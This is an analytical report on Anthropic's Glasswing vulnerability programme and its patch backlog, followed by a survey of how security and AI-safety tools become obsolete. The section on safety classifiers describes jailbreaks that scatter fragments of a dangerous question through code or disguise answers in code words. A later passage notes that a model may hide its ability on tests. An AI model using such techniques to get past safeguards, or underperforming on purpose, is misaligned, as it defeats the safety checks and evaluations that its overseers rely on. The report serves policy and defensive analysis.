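Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, but it had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings, so up to 4,147 were still waiting after review. Some of those were probably duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. It sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because they had asked for everything.

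Patching was slower still. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most projects were still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing details, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. By November the 90 days had passed for everything reported in May, so the first reason no longer explained most of the delay.

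In May Anthropic also reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug. The true average was probably longer, because Glasswing had begun only six weeks earlier and an average based on finished patches would leave out all the slow ones.

Companies fixing their own code were much faster than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They own the code and pay people to repair it, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer. Claude Security then used Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had already released to the public, so these customers didn't need access to Mythos.

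### How many flaws maintainers could fix in six months

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched open-source flaws rose by 532, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, maintainers would patch about 590 in six months. The table compares this estimate with the November totals.

| Group of findings | Number | Share that 590 patches would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the models flagged | 37,966 | 1.6% |
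| Confirmed by reviewers | 6,009 | 10% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 12% |

These shares are somewhat too pessimistic because the models' list contains false alarms and some maintainers had received their reports only days before the count. But even if we generously assume that all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws in more than five months.

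The number of reports more than tripled, but the pace of patching hardly changed. By early September, around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the dashboard showed 421 patches. Maintainers completed roughly three or four a day both before and after that, so finding flaws faster would have done little for these projects. At this pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, though some will turn out to be mistakes or not worth fixing.

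### How patches help attackers

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose an update to a file-sharing program adds a line that rejects file names longer than 255 characters. An attacker who compares the old and new versions can see that the old one mishandles long names. The attacker then has to find a name that does more than crash the program and try it on computers that still run the old version. In an open-source project, the changed line may be public before most users can install the update.

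Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Researchers have long compared software versions by hand to find such flaws, and AI models now do much of this work faster and more cheaply. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Mythos would shorten the time between discovery and exploitation, and that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. GLM-5.3 later built attacks from Firefox patches, which supports the first part of that prediction.

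Organisations are slower to install patches, typically taking three months to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to a study by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details about 45 days after the patch comes out. An organisation that took 90 days to install the patch would be exposed for 45 days after the details became public, and attackers could have studied the patch itself for the full 90.

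In June, the US cyber agency CISA issued a directive that gives federal civilian agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to TechInformed. The directive doesn't apply to private companies. Many hospitals and factories couldn't meet such a deadline because they have to test an update before installing it on equipment that must keep running.

Early access therefore had a benefit that the counts of flaws don't include. Between April and August, fewer attackers had a model that could quickly turn a patch into an attack, so each published fix posed less risk to users who were slow to update. Since GLM-5.3's release, patches for flaws found in the same scans have become more dangerous to those users. The backlog therefore matters more than it would if every unfixed flaw stayed hidden.

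### The dispute over sharing findings

At first, Glasswing's terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners themselves had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were involved. Critics replied that smaller organisations outside the programme could be using the same software without knowing it was vulnerable.

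Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners about looser terms the week before. Partners could now share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public at their own discretion, but they still had to allow time for patches and leave out details that would help an attacker.

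Some secrecy was reasonable, since announcing a flaw before anyone can fix it mostly helps attackers. But a general ban also kept banks from giving each other useful advice on limiting the damage from a flaw, even when that advice didn't include instructions for exploiting it. Anthropic changed the terms in May, so the ban applied for at least the first few weeks of a lead that lasted less than five months.

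### The workload for maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. They were already receiving many poor AI-written reports from other people, and each one took time to rule out.

The best-documented case is the download tool curl. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said that hours of checking had reduced five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos to one low-severity flaw. He saw no sign that Mythos had found more advanced problems than the AI tools curl had already used. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that had become public, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet decided on the other nine.

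The 25 decided reports on curl had a 76% rejection rate, which compares poorly with Anthropic's figure of 94.2%. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so most of the easy flaws were probably gone, and outside reviewers don't check every report first. Less scrutinized projects would probably benefit more from a scan, though they may also have fewer people to deal with the results.

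The high overall volume of vulnerability reports has already changed how the curl project handles them. Since 26 October, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026). Maintainers no longer have to handle each of these reports privately, but attackers can read about the flaws before the project fixes them.

### Whether the restriction was marketing

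Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been Glasswing's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he wrote that the lack of evidence at launch had made him wonder whether the project was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". He counted only 217 fixed flaws, 15 of them since September, and called the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as does Anthropic.

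Garrity's figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The ledger is less complete than the dashboard, which counts 629 patches. The dashboard shows 208 new patches since September, while the ledger shows 15. Garrity had also found 442 CVE entries that credited Anthropic, another sign that the ledger omits many findings. Still, 629 is a small number compared with the nearly 38,000 suspected flaws.

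Garrity also pointed out that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670, and took this to mean that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump mostly reflects a clean-up of Anthropic's records. Anthropic had already sent many of these duplicates to maintainers, which is also unflattering. The 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them better support Garrity's point about delay.

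The sceptics' strongest evidence seems to be that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, one in Ghost, which people use to publish websites, and the other in a file server called Rejetto. Todd adds that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. A low rate doesn't settle the argument, because it could mean that the flaws were unimportant, that defenders fixed them in time (the purpose of the programme), or that nobody has noticed the attacks yet.

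Bruce Schneier, a security writer, objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger addresses part of this complaint. For each listed finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full details, and releases the details later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic didn't change the finding. However, this doesn't show that a finding is important, and the ledger covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings.

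Epoch AI's June analysis supports the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The model's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Its skill at building attacks was a good enough reason to restrict it, though Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The mission is a long-term effort that starts with critical infrastructure and open-source software, and Anthropic plans to extend it to other areas. It includes OSS Scanner and the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. The program's on-site engineers may help more than the scans, since they can work on repairs and installation.

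### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody knows how much safer the restriction made software, because there was no comparison group. Anthropic could have created one by scanning open-source projects in random order and comparing those already scanned with those still waiting. It had more projects than it could scan at once, so this would not have denied help to any project it had room for.

A second comparison could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the funding. Half of the scanned projects would have received Mythos Preview and the other half a public model such as Opus 4.7, with the same budget and reviewer help. After five months, an independent team would have searched all the projects with one strong model and counted the serious flaws that model could still exploit. This would have been more informative than counting patches, because a project can fix 50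 flaws and still have 500 left. The team would also have needed to check how many users had installed the fixed versions.

Researchers could still do a rougher test by running GLM-5.3 on the April and September versions of projects that Anthropic scanned, and of similar projects that it didn't. If the number of flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit fell much more in the scanned projects, the head start probably helped. But Anthropic chose widely used projects, which may have more active maintainers and might have improved faster anyway. GLM-5.3 may also have learned about some of the flaws from patches in its training data.

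Both tests would measure only the benefit of giving defenders access. To measure the effect of withholding the model from everyone else, researchers would need to know how many attacks criminals would have carried out with Mythos Preview between April and August, and how many more flaws defenders outside the programme would have fixed with it.

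## How safety tools become obsolete

Most safety tools lose value as stronger models appear. For example, GLM-5.3 could help measure how much safer software became during 2026, but a program that withstands its attacks may still be vulnerable to a stronger model a few months later.

Safety tools become obsolete for four main reasons. Attackers may grow stronger, as when computers became fast enough to break a cipher. The models being tested may improve until every new one gets full marks. Someone may build a better tool for the same job. Or the maintainer may withdraw the tool, even if people still depend on it. The reason affects how risky it is to keep using the tool. Protecting secrets with a broken cipher is dangerous, whereas a hacking test that the best models have mastered is only unhelpful for assessing those models and may still work well for weaker ones.

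### DES, from standard to withdrawal

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, with a 56-bit key. That year Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could break it in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a much cheaper one, for less than $250,000. It tried about 90 billion keys a second. The time it needed to try every key was:

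2^56 keys ÷ 90 billion keys per second ≈ 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

A typical search, which covers half the keys, would take four to five days. The machine's first success took only 56 hours because it found the key after trying about a quarter of the keys.

Because DES's weakness was its short key, the government could quickly fix it with Triple DES, which runs the cipher three times with different keys. NIST, the US standards agency, included both versions in its *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999). By then it had also started an open competition for a successor. Cryptographers from many countries attacked each other's entries, and in 2001 the winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is faster and stronger.

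NIST withdrew DES in May 2005, nearly seven years after a machine had broken it, because it no longer protected federal information well enough (NIST, 2005). Other standards depended on DES, and NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of 10 Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2005) included one of them, a method for detecting altered data. Ten years later, NIST was still retiring standards that cited withdrawn ones, according to Route Fifty's *NIST retires security standards* (2015).

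Triple DES, a repair meant to serve until AES arrived, lasted much longer. Federal agencies could use it to encrypt data until the end of 2023, more than two decades after AES arrived, though by then only in existing applications and for about 8 megabytes per set of keys.

### Retirement by timetable

NIST now gives each algorithm a status and often announces changes years ahead. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) defines four statuses.

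| Status | Meaning | Example in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | No known security risk when people follow the guidance | AES |
| Deprecated | Still allowed, but the user accepts some risk | Triple DES encryption, until the end of 2023 |
| Disallowed | No longer allowed for protecting data | Encryption with Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher |
| Legacy use | Allowed only for data that already has this protection | Decrypting old Triple DES files |

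The last status matters because an agency that deleted its old software on the day of a ban couldn't read its own archive. But a new cipher can't protect messages that an adversary copied while they were encrypted with the old one and can decrypt later, so the owner has to consider how long the data must stay secret. A cipher expected to be safe only until 2030 is a poor choice in 2019 for records that must stay secret for 15 years.

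Early notice gives manufacturers time to change their products. In 2005, NIST announced plans to retire 80-bit security (Roginsky and Vassilev, 2015), and in 2014 it raised the minimum to 112 bits. It is now giving early notice for public-key methods such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan, under which these methods become deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The most sensitive federal systems have to change sooner, by the end of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).

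A timetable works well when a threat grows fairly predictably, as computer speed did, but less well for a sudden discovery. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to replace their encryption faster. NIST named no algorithms in its own statement the next day. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticised this omission for leaving the public to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs".

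This secrecy makes the status labels less reliable. "Acceptable" means that there is no known risk, but officials may now know of a risk that users don't. If officials changed one algorithm's label, attackers would learn where to look, but hospitals and banks would also learn what to replace first. The case for changing the label gets stronger as more people learn of the discovery.

### Detectors of AI-made text, sound and images

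Some detectors of AI-written text are unreliable even before better language models make detection harder. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text. In the company's tests, it labelled 26% of AI-written passages and 9% of human-written ones as likely to be AI-written. At those rates, if a university ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, it would correctly flag about 26 and wrongly flag about 81, so roughly three-quarters of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

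Deepfake detectors show a clearer decline. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test collection published in 2025, contains real and fake videos, audio recordings and images that circulated online in 2024. Openly available detectors performed much worse on it than on older collections. Their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item, fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A fall of that size would take a nearly perfect detector from an AUC of almost 1 to close to 0.5, the score for guessing.

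Newer fakes were made with different methods, which leave different traces. The new collection also had more varied languages and settings, so better forgery may not explain the whole drop. Detectors improved when researchers retrained them on part of the collection, and commercial detectors also did better than open ones, but neither matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts. Retraining has to continue as long as forgers keep changing their methods. A newspaper that downloaded a detector in 2022 and never updated it might be worse off than one with no detector, if its editors trusted its "genuine" verdicts.

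### Hacking tests that models have mastered

A hacking test can't distinguish between the strongest models once they solve every task in it. GPT-6 Astra solved all 41 tasks in ExploitBench only months after Mythos Preview had scored little more than half. If Astra's successor also solves them all, the test can't show whether the new model is slightly better at hacking than Astra or ten times better.

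The replacement test may not last either, as the UK AI Security Institute found with its hardest simulated network. New tests are often smaller because experts need a long time to prepare good tasks. OpenAI's substitute for ExploitBench used 20 recent software flaws. For a model that solves about half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points with 20 tasks and 15 points with 41. The newer test is therefore worse at detecting small improvements, though it is harder to memorise.

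Testers can keep a test useful for longer by measuring something besides the success rate. Two models may both break into a network, but one may take 30 hours and the other three. Testers can also measure the cost or the number of attempts, or add defenders who respond to the attack. They can also use real software, as OpenAI's specialists did when they gave Astra a browser to attack. Such tests have no maximum score, but models are hard to compare on them because the browser's makers fix the flaws one model finds before the next model arrives.

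### Generations of safety classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers changed because attackers found new methods and the company found cheaper defences. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, announced early in 2025, checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. In automated tests, they cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. But they raised computing costs by 23.7%, and a few people still got past them in a public contest.

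Later attackers scattered harmless-looking fragments of a dangerous question through computer code, then asked the model to put them together. They also got the model to disguise its answer with innocent code words. A classifier that checks only the request or only the answer can easily miss these attacks. In January 2026, Anthropic described a second-generation classifier that checks both together. To save money, Anthropic put a probe in front of it, as it later did for Fable 5. The company reported that the probe cut the new classifier's cost about 40-fold and that the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

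These figures suggest that the second generation was much cheaper to run and interrupted fewer people. They don't show how much safer it was, because the 4.4% came from a fixed set of automated attacks, while the second generation's main security test was 1,700 hours of human testing. Anthropic could have made the comparison clearer by publishing results for both generations against the same set of attacks, both old and new.

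### The closure of Perspective API

A tool can also disappear while thousands of people are using it. Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text from 0 to 1 for how "toxic" it is. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and AI developers used it to filter training data and grade their models. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw said demand for a standalone tool of this kind had fallen. It named no replacement, mentioning only "various tools" that Perspective had inspired, and it is not helping users move to them.

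Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. They argue that much of this research was fragile long before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a fixed version to cite. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The change in version also changed the ranking of 37 language models. A developer who compared a new score with one from an old paper could therefore have mistaken a change in the measuring tool for an improvement in the model.

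Perspective's errors also affected the models that developers graded with it. The service tended to flag African-American English and harmless remarks about being gay as toxic. If a developer used it to filter training data, the model saw less of that language. The same tool might then give the model a good score, so the evaluation couldn't reveal what the filter had removed.

None of the obvious substitutes solves all of these problems. Detoxify, the main open alternative, handles seven languages to Perspective's 18, and it has some of the same faults because it was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model behind the service's name can change from one month to the next. Open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harmful text, but two laboratories with different definitions will get different results.

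Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Future researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ, but they would need the model itself to find out how Perspective would have scored a new text. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the training data. This seems a modest request, since Jigsaw encouraged researchers to use the tool.

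### Legal thresholds for computers

A legal threshold can become obsolete too. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, which foreign governments could use to design weapons. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table gives the levels above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and Russia.

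| Year of decision | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| Mid-2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about six years. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary computers kept passing the old limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer subject to the export rules. A 1997 law also made some changes wait 180 days for congressional review, so a new limit could be partly out of date before it took effect.

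MTOPS also became less useful as a measure, because a buyer who couldn't get one large computer could link many small ones, and a limit on each machine did little to stop this. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006. Like the 40-bit encryption limit and Selective Availability, the computer limit continued to burden lawful users after determined adversaries had found alternatives.

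### Training-compute thresholds for AI

Some AI laws apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. Developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

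As with the old computer limits, more and more ordinary models will exceed these thresholds as chips get cheaper. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, a skill that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the EU's threshold after about 27 months. A fixed threshold could therefore cover many harmless models and miss a small, dangerous one.

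Raising the threshold, as the government did for computers, would fix only the first problem. Lowering it would catch more efficient models but also far more ordinary ones. The threshold also leaves out some sources of ability, such as letting a finished model spend longer on each answer. Lawmakers have partly allowed for these problems by letting the European Commission revise the EU's threshold without a new law and by requiring a California state agency to recommend updates every year.

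Training compute still makes sense as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine closely, but it is a poor basis for the final decision. Executive Order 14409 relies on a measured cyber capability, so the rules still cover a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently. But the test used to measure that capability may become obsolete as models improve, and because the test is classified, outsiders couldn't tell whether that had happened.

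### Problems during a replacement

Users often keep the old tool long after a better one exists. NIST expects the move to quantum-resistant encryption to take 10 to 20 years across all the technology in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that none of 24 major agencies had fully completed the three preparations it examined. Some lacked a complete inventory of their systems, so they couldn't know everything they had to replace.

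Discarding the old tool can also be a mistake. Criminals keep using old deepfake programs after better ones come out, so a detector trained only on recent fakes might miss older kinds. A retrained safety classifier may block new jailbreaks but let through an old one that the previous version blocked, so developers should keep old attacks in their tests even if every recent version has blocked them. An old hacking test remains useful for evaluating small open-weight models. It can also help check the testing itself, because a leading model that suddenly fails easy tasks may have a faulty setup or may be hiding its ability.

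New tools also have the disadvantage that fewer people have tried to break them. In 2006, NIST standardised a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG that was worse than the alternatives already available. The next year, researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. NIST didn't withdraw it until 2014, after leaked documents had increased suspicion that the NSA had done so.

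The replacements for RSA raise a milder form of this concern. Some rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-assisted result that it said lowered "long-term confidence in structured lattices". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the result has no practical effect on today's systems and that the NSA has not changed its advice to use the new standards. For particularly sensitive systems, NIST allows a hybrid of an old method and a new one. The hybrid needs more computing power and is more complicated to build, but an attacker has to break both methods if the two are combined properly.

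### A sound way to retire a tool

When a tool first comes into use, its maintainer should decide what will trigger its retirement. For a cipher, the trigger can be a date, with a deprecation period before the ban. For an AI test, a score makes more sense, because nobody knows when models will reach it. A testing body might start work on a successor when the best model solves half the tasks. Even that could be too late, given how quickly models mastered ExploitBench, so it would be safer to have a harder private test ready from the beginning.

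The old and new tools then need to run side by side. If a laboratory scores the same ten models on both tests, later readers can see roughly how the results correspond. This requires a fixed version of each tool and a record of the settings. Jigsaw's unannounced updates made this comparison impossible for many older Perspective results, although numbering the versions would have taken very little effort.

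Outsiders should have a serious chance to break the replacement before users depend on it. The AES competition gave them that chance in public over several years. A classifier or a test with dangerous answers may need vetted examiners instead, and they may have only a few weeks. In that case, the developer can keep the old safeguard running behind the new one until the new one has proved reliable, if the extra cost and mistaken blocks are tolerable.

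The maintainer also has to find out who uses the tool and tell them what they may still do with it, as NIST does when it allows old ciphers for decryption only. A maintainer that wants to stop altogether can hand the tool to somebody else, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues recommend spreading the funding of such tools across several institutions so that no single institution can end a tool by leaving. They concede that no lasting funding model of this kind exists, and grants usually go to new research rather than maintenance.

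A timetable for retiring a safety tool still needs an emergency procedure in case the tool suddenly fails. Maintainers should know in advance who can shorten a deadline, how to warn the operators of vital systems privately, and when to tell the public which tool has failed. A private warning can give a power company time to switch tools before attackers learn of the weakness. The failure shouldn't stay secret indefinitely, because most people who depend on the tool won't receive the private warning.
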